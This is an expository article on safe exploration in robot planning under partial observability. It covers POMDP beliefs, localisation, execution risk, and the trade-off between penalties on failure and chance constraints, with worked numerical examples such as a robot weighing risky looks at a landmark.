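# Safe exploration during planning: accepting early risk in order to localise

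## Why an agent that does not know where it is may have to take a risk first

Safe exploration is the problem of how an agent, usually a robot, can learn what it needs to know without coming to harm. In the planning version of the problem, the agent already has a model of how it moves, what its sensors report and which events count as disasters, and it uses that model to choose actions before carrying them out. But it may not know its own position. A robot switched on in an office building can have a perfect floor plan and still not know which corridor it is in. To localise, or work out its position from observations, it usually has to move, but it cannot tell which moves are safe until it has localised.

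A planner can often break this circle only by accepting some risk early in exchange for less risk later. Researchers have given several answers to how much risk it should accept, and most of them build on the same model of acting when the state of the world is hidden.

### Hidden states and beliefs

The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, came to artificial intelligence from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with a robot that sometimes overshoots when it moves through a large office building and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward function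 R(s, a). An agent in a Markov decision process always knows its state. An agent in a POMDP does not see s′ and instead receives an observation o from a set of possible observations. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′.

What should such an agent go by? If it responds only to its latest observation, it will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. If it acts on the single most probable position, it will treat a 51% guess like a near certainty. Kaelbling and colleagues have it keep a belief instead, a probability distribution b over all the states it may be in. After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

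b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the uncertain motion. The factor O then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In one of their examples, four squares lie in a row from west to east. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The robot starts on one of the three plain squares, with probability 1/3 each. It moves east and does not see the goal. It can now be on square 2 only if it came from square 1 (0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3), and on square 4 only if it was already there and pushed against the wall (again 0.3). Failed moves from squares 1 and 2 leave it on square 1 with a total probability of about 0.067.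 The remaining third was on the goal, which the observation rules out. Dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives a belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for squares 1 to 4. After another move east with no goal in sight, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, because it has moved east twice without seeing the goal.

A policy in a POMDP assigns an action to every belief. It needs no other memory, because the belief already contains everything from the agent's past that is relevant to its present state. The model has no special class of actions for gathering information. Any action may both change the world and reveal something about it; Kaelbling and colleagues remark that a robot may learn it is in a dead end by crashing. An information-gathering action is therefore any action the agent takes at least partly because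 the result will make its belief more precise.

A robot's possible positions on a real floor form a continuum, and the update has an exact solution only in special cases. The most familiar is the Kalman filter, which assumes linear motion and Gaussian noise and represents the belief as a single bell-shaped curve. A lost robot often needs a belief with more than one peak, because it may be nearly certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but uncertain whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh.

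Particle filters handle beliefs of this shape. *Particle Filters in Robotics* (Thrun, 2013) gives the basic algorithm. The filter starts by drawing a large number of states, called particles, from the initial belief. At each step it moves every particle by a random draw from the motion model. It then samples a new set from the moved particles, with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to how well it explains the new observation. Particles in implausible places tend to disappear, and those in plausible places multiply. In Thrun's illustration, the particles start scattered over a whole building. After the robot drives along a symmetrical corridor, they form two clusters because the corridor looks the same from either end. They collapse into one cluster when the robot enters an office that looks different from all the others. As few as 50 particles have been enough for small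 soccer-playing robots, but the number needed generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state.

### Neither safe nor arrived

The two clusters in the corridor are more than an inconvenience. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, study tasks in which a robot must reach a goal region while it avoids an unsafe one, and they state both requirements as probabilities:

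reach: at some time t, Pr[the robot is in the goal region] ≥ 1 − δ₁

avoid: Pr[the robot stays out of the unsafe region from time 0 to T] ≥ 1 − δ₂

The designer chooses the two tolerances. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be anywhere along a ten-metre line on an open floor, the goal is a one-metre stretch of that line, and the sensors provide no useful information. However the robot moves, the ten metres of possible positions move with it, so the goal never holds more than a tenth of the probability. The robot may be standing on the goal, but it cannot certify that it is. A hole in the floor creates the same difficulty for the other requirement, because a path that avoids the hole from one starting point can lead into it from another.

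Vahs and colleagues conclude that the task already requires information gathering, so the designer does not need to add it as a third objective. This applies both to their robot, which localises by bumping into walls, and to an underwater vehicle that has to surface for a position fix.

The same conclusion follows from older theory by a different argument. In a POMDP, the expected reward of the best policy tends to be higher when the agent is more certain of its state, because it can then pick the action that suits that state. Information is therefore valuable even if the reward function does not reward it directly. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with the tiger problem, in which an agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent may also listen, which loses 1 point and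 identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, when its belief that the tiger is on that side has risen from 0.5 to about 0.97. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five growls.

Listening to the tiger, however, only takes one point off the score and cannot end the run. A robot that maps a collapsed building or a minefield has to go near things that can destroy it. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Information is Worth the Risk* that losing the robot also ends all later observations. Two routes expected to yield the same information can therefore differ greatly in value. To compare them, a planner needs a measure of danger that covers the whole run.

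### Failure and execution risk

A failure is the event that the safety limit forbids, either entering a certain state or taking a certain action in it. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) divides the states into safe states and failure states. The mission ends as soon as the robot enters a failure state, because the failures considered, such as wrecking an exploration vehicle, are disasters. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) uses a set F of forbidden state-action pairs, which also covers cases like the tiger problem, where opening a door is fatal in one state and profitable in the other.

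Execution risk is the probability that a policy π, followed from a belief b, fails at any time before the end of the run:

execution risk(π, b) = Pr[(s₀, a₀) ∈ F or (s₁, a₁) ∈ F or (s₂, a₂) ∈ F or … | π, b]

The overall risk of failure depends on the whole policy. A single action has only an immediate risk, and an action with low immediate risk may still lead to a situation where every continuation is dangerous. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derived the overall risk systematically for POMDPs in *RAO*. Hidden states complicate the derivation because a robot may already have failed without noticing. Ayton and Williams avoid this by assuming that the agent can observe its state, so it always knows that it has not yet failed.

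Risk now and risk later combine by a simple rule. If the next step fails with probability p, and the rest of the policy fails with probability p′ given that the robot survives the step, the total is

p + (1 − p) p′

since the robot can run into the later danger only if it is still there to do so. Moss and colleagues reach the same expression by assuming that present and future failures are independent; when p′ is conditional on survival, as here, the rule is exact. The later risk p′ is itself an average over everything the robot may observe after the step, because the policy prescribes different actions for different observations. This is how a dangerous look can make a policy safer: it adds to p and can take more than that away from p′.

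### A robot, a ledge and a landmark

A small example, a harsher variant of the tiger problem, illustrates this trade. A robot is at either A or B, with probability 0.5 each. The goal is to the left from A and to the right from B, and a wrong turn is a failure. Before turning, the robot may look at a landmark up to twice, but each look requires travelling past a ledge. Each trip carries a 2% chance of a fall, which is also a failure, and the chance is the same from A as from B. If the robot does not fall, it reads the landmark correctly with probability 0.95, and errors on separate looks are independent.

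The robot updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. If the first reading indicates A, the probability of A becomes 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95. A second reading of A raises it to 0.9025 / 0.905, or about 0.997, while a second reading of B returns it to its starting value of 0.5.

Four policies are enough to show what is at stake.

| Policy | Success | Execution risk | Part of the risk from the ledge | Stops short of the goal |
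|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One look, then go | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Two looks, go only if they agree | 0.867 | 0.042 | 0.0396 | 0.091 |

Waiting is safe but achieves nothing. Guessing succeeds half the time. With one look, the robot survives the ledge with probability 0.98 and then turns the right way with probability 0.95, so it succeeds with probability 0.931. Its execution risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069. With two looks, it survives both trips past the ledge with probability 0.98² = 0.9604. Both readings are right with probability 0.9025 and both are wrong with probability 0.0025, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.867 and turns the wrong way with probability 0.0024. Adding the 0.0396 probability of falling gives an execution risk of 0.042.

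About 94% of the two-look policy's risk comes before the robot knows where it is, and the turn contributes the remaining 6%. Under the one-look policy, only 29% of the risk comes from the ledge, and the rest comes from a turn that the robot makes with a belief of 0.95. The two-look policy is therefore nearly twice as dangerous in its opening phase but still clearly safer over the whole run.

If a robot has survived its first look and now holds a belief of 0.95, going immediately gives it a 5% risk of failure at the turn. Looking again carries a 2% risk on the ledge, but if the robot then goes only when the looks agree, its risk at the turn falls to 0.25%. Its total remaining risk is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 2.2%.

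The readings conflict in about 9% of runs, and the policy in the table then stops the robot. If the robot guessed instead, its execution risk would be 0.088, which is higher than with a single look, so a second look helps only if the robot is allowed to stop. But under this policy the probability of success falls from 0.931 to 0.867. Whether the lower risk is worth this depends on how bad a failure is compared with a missed goal.

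With a 5% reading error, the second look lowers the total risk only if one trip past the ledge carries less than about a 4.8% chance of a fall. The result depends even more on the two readings having independent errors. If glare on the landmark spoiled both readings in the same way, they would always agree, so the second look would add no information and the execution risk would again be 0.088. Thrun warns that every probabilistic model of a robot is wrong to some degree, and in particular that such models falsely assume independence.

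A rule that limits the risk of each action separately would work badly here. If a designer forbade any action with more than a 1% chance of failure, the rule would rightly exclude the guess, but it would also exclude the look, and the robot would wait forever. A 2% limit would let the robot look twice and then turn if the results agreed. The designer could hardly know which limit to choose without first working out the whole policy.

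### Position, drift and surroundings

The robot by the ledge is uncertain only about its starting position. Thrun calls the general task global localisation. He distinguishes it from position tracking, in which the error is always small, and from the harder kidnapped-robot problem, in which someone moves a well-localised robot elsewhere and gives it no information about the move, as judges at robot soccer matches have done. If the robot's own motion is reliable, uncertainty about the start does not return once the robot has resolved it, which favours a plan that takes its risk early.

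Even a robot that knows exactly where it started accumulates small errors as it moves, so its position becomes uncertain again. Ayton and Williams motivate their work with an underwater vehicle searching for valuable samples, for instance in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. Its position uncertainty typically grows with time, so the probability of a collision depends on the order in which it visits the sampling sites as well as on the sites themselves. It may be able to pass a rock safely in the first hour but not in the fifth. *BLT* (2026), which presents a planner for robots of this sort, describes how a geometrically short path through places with little to observe can let uncertainty grow until the robot no longer meets its limits on collision or on reaching the goal. In one of its examples, the robot first makes a detour to bring a building within range of its laser scanner. Once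 it is more certain of its position, it can take a shorter route through a narrow corridor. A robot that drifts has to localise repeatedly, so the planner has to decide when to localise as well as whether to.

The environment may also be unknown. The robots that Srivastava and colleagues simulate know their own position but have to find the hazards. Each cell c of their grid has a probability b(c) of containing a hazard and a lethality ℓ(c), the probability that the hazard destroys a robot that meets it. A path then fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − b(c)ℓ(c)), where the product runs over the cells the robot visits. A path through three cells, each with a 10% chance of a hazard that is lethal half the time, has about a 14% chance of failure. Observing a landmark would not reduce that risk, because it does not come from uncertainty about the robot's position. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State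 and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) models the two sources of uncertainty separately for the same reason, with one probability distribution for where the robot is and separate predictions for where moving obstacles will go.

When the surroundings are unknown, an estimate that a route is safe is also further from proof. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) observes that a low estimated risk for a route does not certify the cells that the robot will sweep. Sources of uncertainty can also compound each other. Thrun notes that when a robot builds its map as it moves, errors about its own position cause systematic errors about where everything else is.

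The word "exploration" has another meaning in this literature, which is easy to confuse with the first. Many planners use tree search. They simulate an action, then a possible observation, then another action, building a tree of possible futures before the robot moves. The search must divide its effort between branches that already look good and branches it has hardly tried, and Moss and colleagues, like most writers on the subject, use "exploration" to mean trying the less-tested branches. This does no harm, because only a simulated robot goes over the ledge. It can do so ten thousand times using only some computing time, and each fall improves the estimate of how dangerous the real ledge is.

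## 1960 to 2010: planning to gain information, with danger priced as a cost

The idea that one action can both steer a system and reveal something about it is older than mobile robots. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed it in 1960 and 1961 for machines whose behaviour the engineer does not fully know, and called it dual control. His controller has to push the machine towards its objective, but it also has to disturb it enough to learn how it responds, so that later pushes work better. A driver does something similar by tapping the brakes on a road that may be icy to test its grip. The tap slows the car a little, and on a bad enough road it could start a skid.

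*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes Feldbaum's controller as a mixture of probing and caution. The controller must probe enough to learn how to run the machine well, but too much probing makes the machine run badly. Ordinary adaptive controllers use only past observations. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that a dual controller also takes future observations into account. This makes the exact problem very hard, partly because adding the unknown quantities to the state makes the dynamics nonlinear, even if the physical system is linear. Most later work on dual control has therefore consisted of approximations.

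There is an exact test for whether probing can help at all. Let the estimation error be the difference between the true state and its expected value, given all observations and controls so far. In the definition that *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) uses, the controls have no dual effect of order r if the r-th central moment of this error does not depend on them. For r = 2 that moment is the variance, so without a dual effect the agent will be equally uncertain whatever it does. A Kalman filter with constant sensor noise is the standard case. In one dimension, if the belief has variance σ² before a reading and the sensor noise has variance w, the variance after the reading is

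σ′² = σ²w / (σ² + w)

The control does not appear in this formula. With a quadratic cost, the best controller can steer as if its estimate were correct. But if w depends on the robot's position, the control affects the result through w, and it may be worth moving to a place with a better view.

### Information has value without a bonus

The same reasoning applies when the unknown quantity is the agent's own position. In 1965 Karl Johan Åström showed that a decision problem with a hidden state becomes an ordinary one if the state is replaced by the agent's belief about it. In 1973 Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik described how the best achievable reward depends on that belief when the number of steps is finite. Their result explains why listening was worthwhile in the tiger problem even without a reward for learning.

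A complete plan specifies what to do after every possible observation. Its expected reward is α(s) if the true state is s, and Σₛ b(s) α(s) for an agent with belief b, which is a straight-line function of b. The value V(b) is the expected reward of the best plan for that belief, so its graph follows whichever line is highest at each point. The graph is therefore convex, meaning it can bend upwards but never downwards.

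Now let the agent receive an observation o before it commits itself. It will end up with one of several beliefs bₒ, and these average out to the belief it started with. If it kept to its original plan whatever it observed, it would earn V(b) on average. Choosing the best plan for each bₒ can only improve on that, so

Σₒ Pr(o) V(bₒ) ≥ V(b)

The two sides are equal if the same plan is best after every observation, so information has value only if it may change what the agent does.

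The robot by the ledge shows how this works when looking is dangerous. Suppose it earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 10 for a failure, and let p be the probability that it started at A. Turning left is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, turning right is worth 1 − 11p, and waiting is worth 0. At p = 0.5 either turn is worth −4.5, so a robot that cannot look should wait. A reading of the landmark moves p to 0.95 or 0.05, and the better turn is then worth 0.45. Looking carries a 2% risk of failure at the ledge, so one look is worth 0.98 × 0.45 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.241. This is more than waiting is worth, so the robot should look.

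This settles the matter in principle, but V is very hard to compute. Platt, Tedrake and colleagues noted in *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (2010) that the number of flat pieces in the graph of V can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the plan. Roy and Thrun wrote in *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots* (1999) that a POMDP policy makes exactly the right compromise between efficiency and certainty of reaching the goal, but that nobody could compute one for a real robot with millions of possible states. Roboticists therefore put an explicit term for uncertainty back into the objective and looked for problems small enough to solve.

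### Robots that move in order to localise

Most localisation programs of the 1990s were passive. They estimated the robot's position from whatever the sensors happened to report and had no influence on where the robot went. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1998), in *Active Markov Localization for Mobile Robots*, gave the localisation program control of the motors. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the belief,

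H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log b(s)

which is zero when the robot is certain and largest when all positions are equally likely. The utility U(a) of an action is the amount by which the robot expects entropy to fall after it has acted and sensed. The robot chooses the action that maximises U(a) − βC(a), where C(a) is the cost of getting there and β sets the relative importance of cost and certainty. This is the same as minimising the expected remaining entropy plus β times the cost. In the experiments β was 1.

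An action in this system is a target point relative to the robot, such as nine metres back and four to the left. Shorter actions would not do, because no single step along a symmetrical corridor reveals anything. But a target nine metres back may be a doorway if the robot is in one place and a wall if it is in another. Fox and colleagues average over the belief:

P_occ(a) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr[the point that a reaches from s is occupied]

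The cost of a path is the sum of these probabilities over the points on it. This sum is close to a measure of risk, because it is an upper bound on the probability that at least one point is blocked. However, the planner only weighs it against expected information, so it can choose a path through a probable wall if the expected information is high enough. A separate collision-avoidance program kept the robot from hitting things by reacting to obstacles as the sensors detected them.

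The tests took place in a real office corridor, with a robot that carried 24 ultrasound sensors and did not know its starting position. Random wandering and wall following failed to localise it in all ten trials, while the active method succeeded in every one of more than twenty. In the run that the paper describes, the robot first moved at random for about ten metres, until it had narrowed its location to six likely positions. It then drove to the end of the corridor, which left two, and entered an office where it could tell from the furniture which was correct. It had to start at random because the method's calculation was feasible only for a handful of candidate positions. It could safely move without a plan when it knew least about its position because its sensors could detect a wall before it got there.

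In another experiment the robot drove up and down a corridor and could read only one sensor at a time. The corridor was symmetric except for a single box, which only the ultrasound sensors could detect. The robot became certain of its position in under 400 seconds when it chose sensors by expected entropy, but was still uncertain at the end of the run when it chose them at random. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy, looking only one target ahead, and that it is bound to fail in some situations, though they never encountered one. *Deep Active Localization* (2019) later described the work as more of a proof of concept, because the entropy calculation is efficient only in low-dimensional state spaces.

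Entropy is also a weak guide to dangerous decisions because it does not reflect how the agent will use the information. Suppose the ledge robot could take only one reading, with 90% accuracy. At a penalty of 10, its belief after the reading would be 0.9, and turning would be worth 11 × 0.9 − 10 = −0.1. The robot would still do better to wait, so the reading would be worthless, even though it would lower the entropy of the robot's belief from 1 bit to 0.47. A planner that rewards entropy reduction would accept risk on the ledge to get that reading.

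A robot that starts out knowing its position has the easier problem of not getting lost. Ships without satellite navigation stay near the coast so that they can take bearings from it. *Coastal Navigation* (Roy, Burgard and colleagues, 1998) applied this idea to a robot in a museum. For each cell of the floor plan, the team computed how uncertain the robot would be about its position after one set of laser readings there, allowing for visitors, who are more likely to block longer beams. The planner then minimises a weighted sum of this uncertainty and an ordinary travel cost over the cells of the path. The travel cost of a cell rises with the probability that an obstacle occupies it. The team chose the two weights by experiment.

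Their robot Minerva used the planner for two weeks in the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History, where it covered 44 kilometres among some 50,000 visitors. Between the same two points, with the laser's range limited to 3 metres, average entropy along the route was 3.3 with the coastal planner and 4.4 with a conventional one. To stay better localised, the robot drove about a quarter further, 109.8 metres instead of 87.0. The advantage disappeared when the laser's range covered the whole hall. Roy and colleagues measured uncertainty and distance, but did not report whether the coastal routes led to fewer collisions.

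The planner added up a fixed penalty for each cell, so it could avoid places where the robot would become uncertain, but it could not represent how visiting a wall would reduce uncertainty the robot already had. Roy and Thrun fixed this by adding entropy to the state, so that the planner searches over position and uncertainty together. The reward for arriving falls in proportion to the entropy left at the goal. In the museum, the new planner sent the robot towards an obstacle to localise and then across open floor. In their comparisons, the robot arrived less uncertain than it did with a conventional planner at every laser range tried. To keep the search manageable, they assumed that the belief always has a single Gaussian peak. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails for moving robots, and it rules out the two-cluster belief of a robot lost in a symmetrical corridor.

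Roy and Thrun add a penalty for moving close to an obstacle and make the penalty for a collision infinite. An infinite penalty is reasonable if the planner knows for certain which actions cause collisions. But it rules out every useful action when each one carries some chance of disaster, as on the ledge.

Dudek, Romanik and Whitesides (1998), in *Localizing a Robot with Minimum Travel*, minimise the distance a robot travels before it knows its position, without accounting for danger. Their robot has a map, a compass and a range sensor, and its first view fits k different places on the map. Finding the strategy with the shortest worst-case journey is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They therefore propose a simple rule. The robot overlays k copies of the map so that the possible starting points coincide, then finds the nearest spot from which its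 view would rule out at least one of them. It goes there, looks, returns to its starting point and repeats the process with the remaining candidates.

If d is the length of the shortest round trip that would let a robot confirm a position it already knew, a robot following this rule never travels more than (k − 1)d, and no other rule has a better guarantee of that form. The rule can still do badly on particular maps. On one map in the paper, the robot tries up to k − 1 short side passages one after another, although a single trip down an only slightly longer passage would have determined its position.

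The rule also never sends the robot through a wall. Suppose the robot follows a path that would be clear if it had started at place i, but it really started at place j, where a wall crosses the path. Just short of the wall, the view differs between the two cases. That viewpoint is closer than the end of the path, so a robot that always goes to the nearest useful viewpoint would have gone there first. The search for information therefore keeps the robot safe without a separate safety rule. But the proof assumes that the robot moves without error and sees every wall before reaching it, and it does not cover dangers like the ledge, which remain after the robot sees them. Dudek and colleagues did not test the strategy on a real robot.

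### Into the light, away from the goal

Platt and colleagues devised a small problem that has since become a standard test of whether a planner will go out of its way for information. A robot on a plane has to reach the origin, (0, 0), and be confident that it is there. Its sensors report its position with noise that depends on the light, and the variance of that noise is

w(x) = ½(5 − x)²

where x is the horizontal coordinate. At the goal the variance is 12.5, at x = 4 it is only 0.5, and at x = 5 it vanishes.

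The robot starts at (2.5, 0) but believes it is near (2, 2), with a variance of 5 in each direction. By the formula for σ′², one reading at the goal would reduce that variance from 5 to about 3.6, and one at x = 4 would reduce it to about 0.45. The robot would need 25 readings at the goal to learn as much as it would from one at x = 4.

The planner minimises a total cost. Each step adds a cost for the squared distance between the centre of the belief and the desired position, and for the squared size of the move. The final step adds a large cost for any remaining variance, and the centre of the belief must by then lie on the goal. The plan with the lowest total cost first moves right, away from the goal, stays for a while near x = 5, where the noise is lowest, and then heads for the origin. In the paper's simulated run, the robot first moves in line with its mistaken belief. As the light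 improves, its readings correct the mistake, and from the brightest point it follows a nearly straight line to the goal. A robot that starts 2.5 units from its goal therefore travels at least 7.5 units. In a one-dimensional version in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022), the best planners also localise at the light before they go to the goal.

Platt and colleagues make the plan easier to compute by assuming that the robot will always get the most likely sensor reading. Without this assumption, a full plan needs a branch for every possible reading at every step, because the readings are unknown before the robot moves. For a Gaussian belief, the most likely reading is roughly the one the robot would get if it stood exactly at the centre of the belief. The planned centre therefore never jumps, the variance shrinks by a known amount at each step, and the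 branching tree becomes a single path. *iX-BSP* (2021) describes the assumption as very common and says that it drastically reduces complexity but worsens performance.

During the run the robot updates its belief with its real readings and replans whenever the belief strays too far from the plan. Platt and colleagues prove that it replans only a finite number of times under certain conditions, including deterministic motion and a planner that always finds a plan. A reading can move the centre of the belief a long way only if the robot gives it a lot of weight, and such a reading also reduces the variance by at least a fixed amount. After a finite number of these readings, the variance is too small for another to move the belief that far. The light-dark problem seems to suit the method well. *Active Perception and Control from PrSTL Specifications* (2021) simulated 100 runs of a light-dark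 plan, and the beliefs stayed close to the path predicted from the most likely readings.

In other problems, assuming the most likely observation leads to wrong predictions. After one look at the landmark, the ledge robot's most likely second reading agrees with the first. A planner that assumes they will agree calculates that two looks succeed with probability 0.98² × 0.997, or about 0.96, against 0.93 for one look, so it would choose the second look even if failure carried no penalty. The true probability for two looks is 0.87, because the robot has to stop when the readings conflict. The assumption is worse for object search. If the object is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, the most likely result of opening any one of them is to find nothing. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents by Distilling Belief-Space Task and Motion* (2026) points out that a planner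 that assumes the most likely observation therefore never predicts finding the object. That paper's planner instead predicts what the robot would observe in the most likely state.

Platt and colleagues write that planning for one outcome and replanning after surprises works well when no outcome is terrible, but that such a planner cannot hedge against an unlikely disaster. This is the most important limitation for safety. In their light-dark problem, the detour to the light takes time and effort, but nothing on the way or in the dark can damage the robot. If the route crossed a ledge with a 2% chance of a fall, the robot would most likely survive. A planner that assumed the most likely outcome, as it does for sensor readings, would therefore ignore the risk, and replanning would not help after a fall.

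### What a penalty buys

Even when the planner considers every outcome, the designer can express danger as a penalty. *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (2022) does this in a version of the light-dark problem with forbidden regions. The reward at each step is minus the expected distance to the goal minus the entropy of the belief, and each crossing into a forbidden region subtracts another 10. One crossing therefore reduces the reward as much as being ten units further from the goal for one step. Whether 10 is the right penalty depends on the consequences of a crossing for a real robot, and the penalty alone does not determine how often the robot will cross.

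We can calculate the penalty's effect exactly for the ledge robot. If the robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses λ for a failure, each policy's expected value is its probability of success minus λ times its execution risk.

| Policy | Execution risk | Worth at λ = 1 | Worth at λ = 10 | Worth at λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess | 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | −12 |
| One look, then go | 0.069 | 0.862 | 0.241 | −0.794 |
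| Two looks, go only if they agree | 0.042 | 0.825 | 0.447 | −0.183 |

Guessing is never best, because taking one look has both a higher chance of success and a lower risk. A second look reduces success by 0.064 and risk by 0.027, so two looks are better than one when λ exceeds 0.064 / 0.027, or about 2.4. When λ exceeds 0.867 / 0.042, or about 20.6, waiting is better than two looks and the robot stays where it is.

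A designer who wants an execution risk of at most 5% would therefore have to choose λ between 2.4 and 20.6, and could find that range only by first working out the risk and success of every policy. The range also changes with the environment. If the chance of a fall on each trip rises from 2% to 3%, λ = 10 still selects two looks, but the execution risk is now 6.1%, which is over the designer's limit. The robot's reward function hasn't changed, and under it the goal is still worth the extra danger.

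As λ rises, the risk also changes in jumps, from 6.9% to 4.2% and then to zero. A designer who would accept a 6% risk therefore has to choose a λ that gives 4.2% or zero, which leaves part of the allowance unused. If the designer would accept only 4%, λ has to be above 20.6, and the robot never leaves its starting point.

The advantage of the penalty is that it puts failure and success on the same scale. Failure becomes one more entry in the reward function, so the designer can use any ordinary POMDP planner unchanged. The designer also has to state how much success is worth one failure, which a limit on risk alone leaves unspecified. A λ of 10 means that one failure cancels out ten goals reached. This is a natural way to reason about a robot whose loss costs about as much as ten deliveries bring in, and it would be strange to insist on a 5% limit if slightly more risk brought much more success.

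A single reward also makes decisions consistent over time. At λ = 25 the ledge robot should not set out, but if it has already survived one trip and holds one reading, it should look again. A second look, followed by a turn only if the readings agree, succeeds with probability 0.884 and fails with probability 0.022, so at λ = 25 it is worth about 0.32. The two decisions are consistent because the danger of the first trip is past and the robot still has the reading. It can choose from its present belief and the number of looks it has left, without a record of the risk it has already taken.

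A designer who needs a particular level of risk can still tune λ by solving the problem, calculating the execution risk of the resulting policy, raising λ if the risk is too high, and solving again. This takes a few lines of arithmetic for the ledge, but for a robot with millions of possible states, each new value of λ means solving another large planning problem. The designer also has to repeat the tuning whenever the map, the sensors or the value of the goal changes.

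## 2008 to 2016: limiting the probability of failure over the whole run

A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of failure can skip the tuning and give the planner that figure directly. The reward then contains no penalty, and the planner searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose execution risk does not exceed the risk limit Δ. For the robot by the ledge, Δ = 0.05 rules out both guessing and looking only once. The robot looks twice because that succeeds most often among the remaining policies.

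A limit and a penalty can lead to different decisions when the danger changes. If the chance of a fall on each trip past the ledge rises to 3%, a planner with a penalty weight of 10 still sends the robot out, while a planner with a 5% limit keeps it where it is. The planner with the limit would keep the robot there even if the goal were worth a thousand times as much, because the limit doesn't depend on the value of success.

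Researchers who turned to limits on the probability of failure had found penalties hard to use. Undurti and How (2010), in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, planned for a team of human and robotic first responders in a city, and large penalties gave poor solutions even in a fairly simple version of the problem. Their planner searches a fixed number of steps ahead. It estimates the cost beyond that point using a policy, computed in advance, that keeps the constrained cost as low as possible, and it discards branches that look unsafe even under that policy. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, object that the results of a penalty depend too much on its exact value, so the robot takes either too much risk or too little.

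### Two accounts for every plan

A constrained POMDP adds a cost function C(s, a) and a threshold c to the ordinary model:

maximise E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ c

Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, gave an exact method for solving constrained POMDPs. Their method represents each plan with two straight lines, one for its expected reward and one for its expected cost. At each belief, the planner excludes the plans whose expected cost is above the threshold and picks the one with the highest expected reward from the rest.

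The added constraint makes the calculation much harder. An ordinary planner keeps its list of plans short by deleting plans that are not the best at any belief, and a linear program can test for this quickly. With the constraint, a rival plan counts only at beliefs where it meets the threshold. Each comparison therefore needs a yes-or-no variable, which turns the test into a mixed-integer program. Isom and colleagues expected their method to suit only problems of modest size.

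Isom and colleagues give the example of a monitor that watches a process for a change. The change has a 1% chance of happening at each step, and the monitor gets only noisy readings. It should raise the alarm as soon as possible after the change, with at most a 20% chance of a false alarm. Waiting for another reading is an information-gathering action that takes time. They report that, after four rounds of calculation, the best rule is to raise the alarm once the probability of a change exceeds 0.40, whereas a more conservative rule would wait for 0.80.

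The figure of 0.40 is hard to reconcile with the limit. In the model, the most informative reading multiplies the odds of a change by four, so it can raise the probability from 0.40 to at most about 0.73. If the monitor ran until it raised an alarm, more than a quarter of its alarms would be false. The discrepancy may arise because four rounds of calculation cover only the next four steps.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, found a different weakness in the method of Isom and colleagues. The method applies the full limit at every stage of the calculation, so it also discards plans whose risk is within the limit over the whole run but exceeds it when measured from some point in the middle. Suppose one run in a hundred leads to a place where every continuation has a 30% risk. Those runs add only 0.3 percentage points to the execution risk,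 so a planner with a 5% limit may be right to accept them.

### Average cost and probability of failure

Isom and colleagues and Kim and colleagues constrain expected cost, which is an average, whereas a chance constraint limits a probability. The two constraints are equivalent if a failure has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the run ends at the first failure, because the average cost per run then equals the probability of failure. Khonji and colleagues prove that every chance-constrained POMDP has an equivalent expected-cost version, so any method for solving expected-cost problems can also solve chance-constrained ones.

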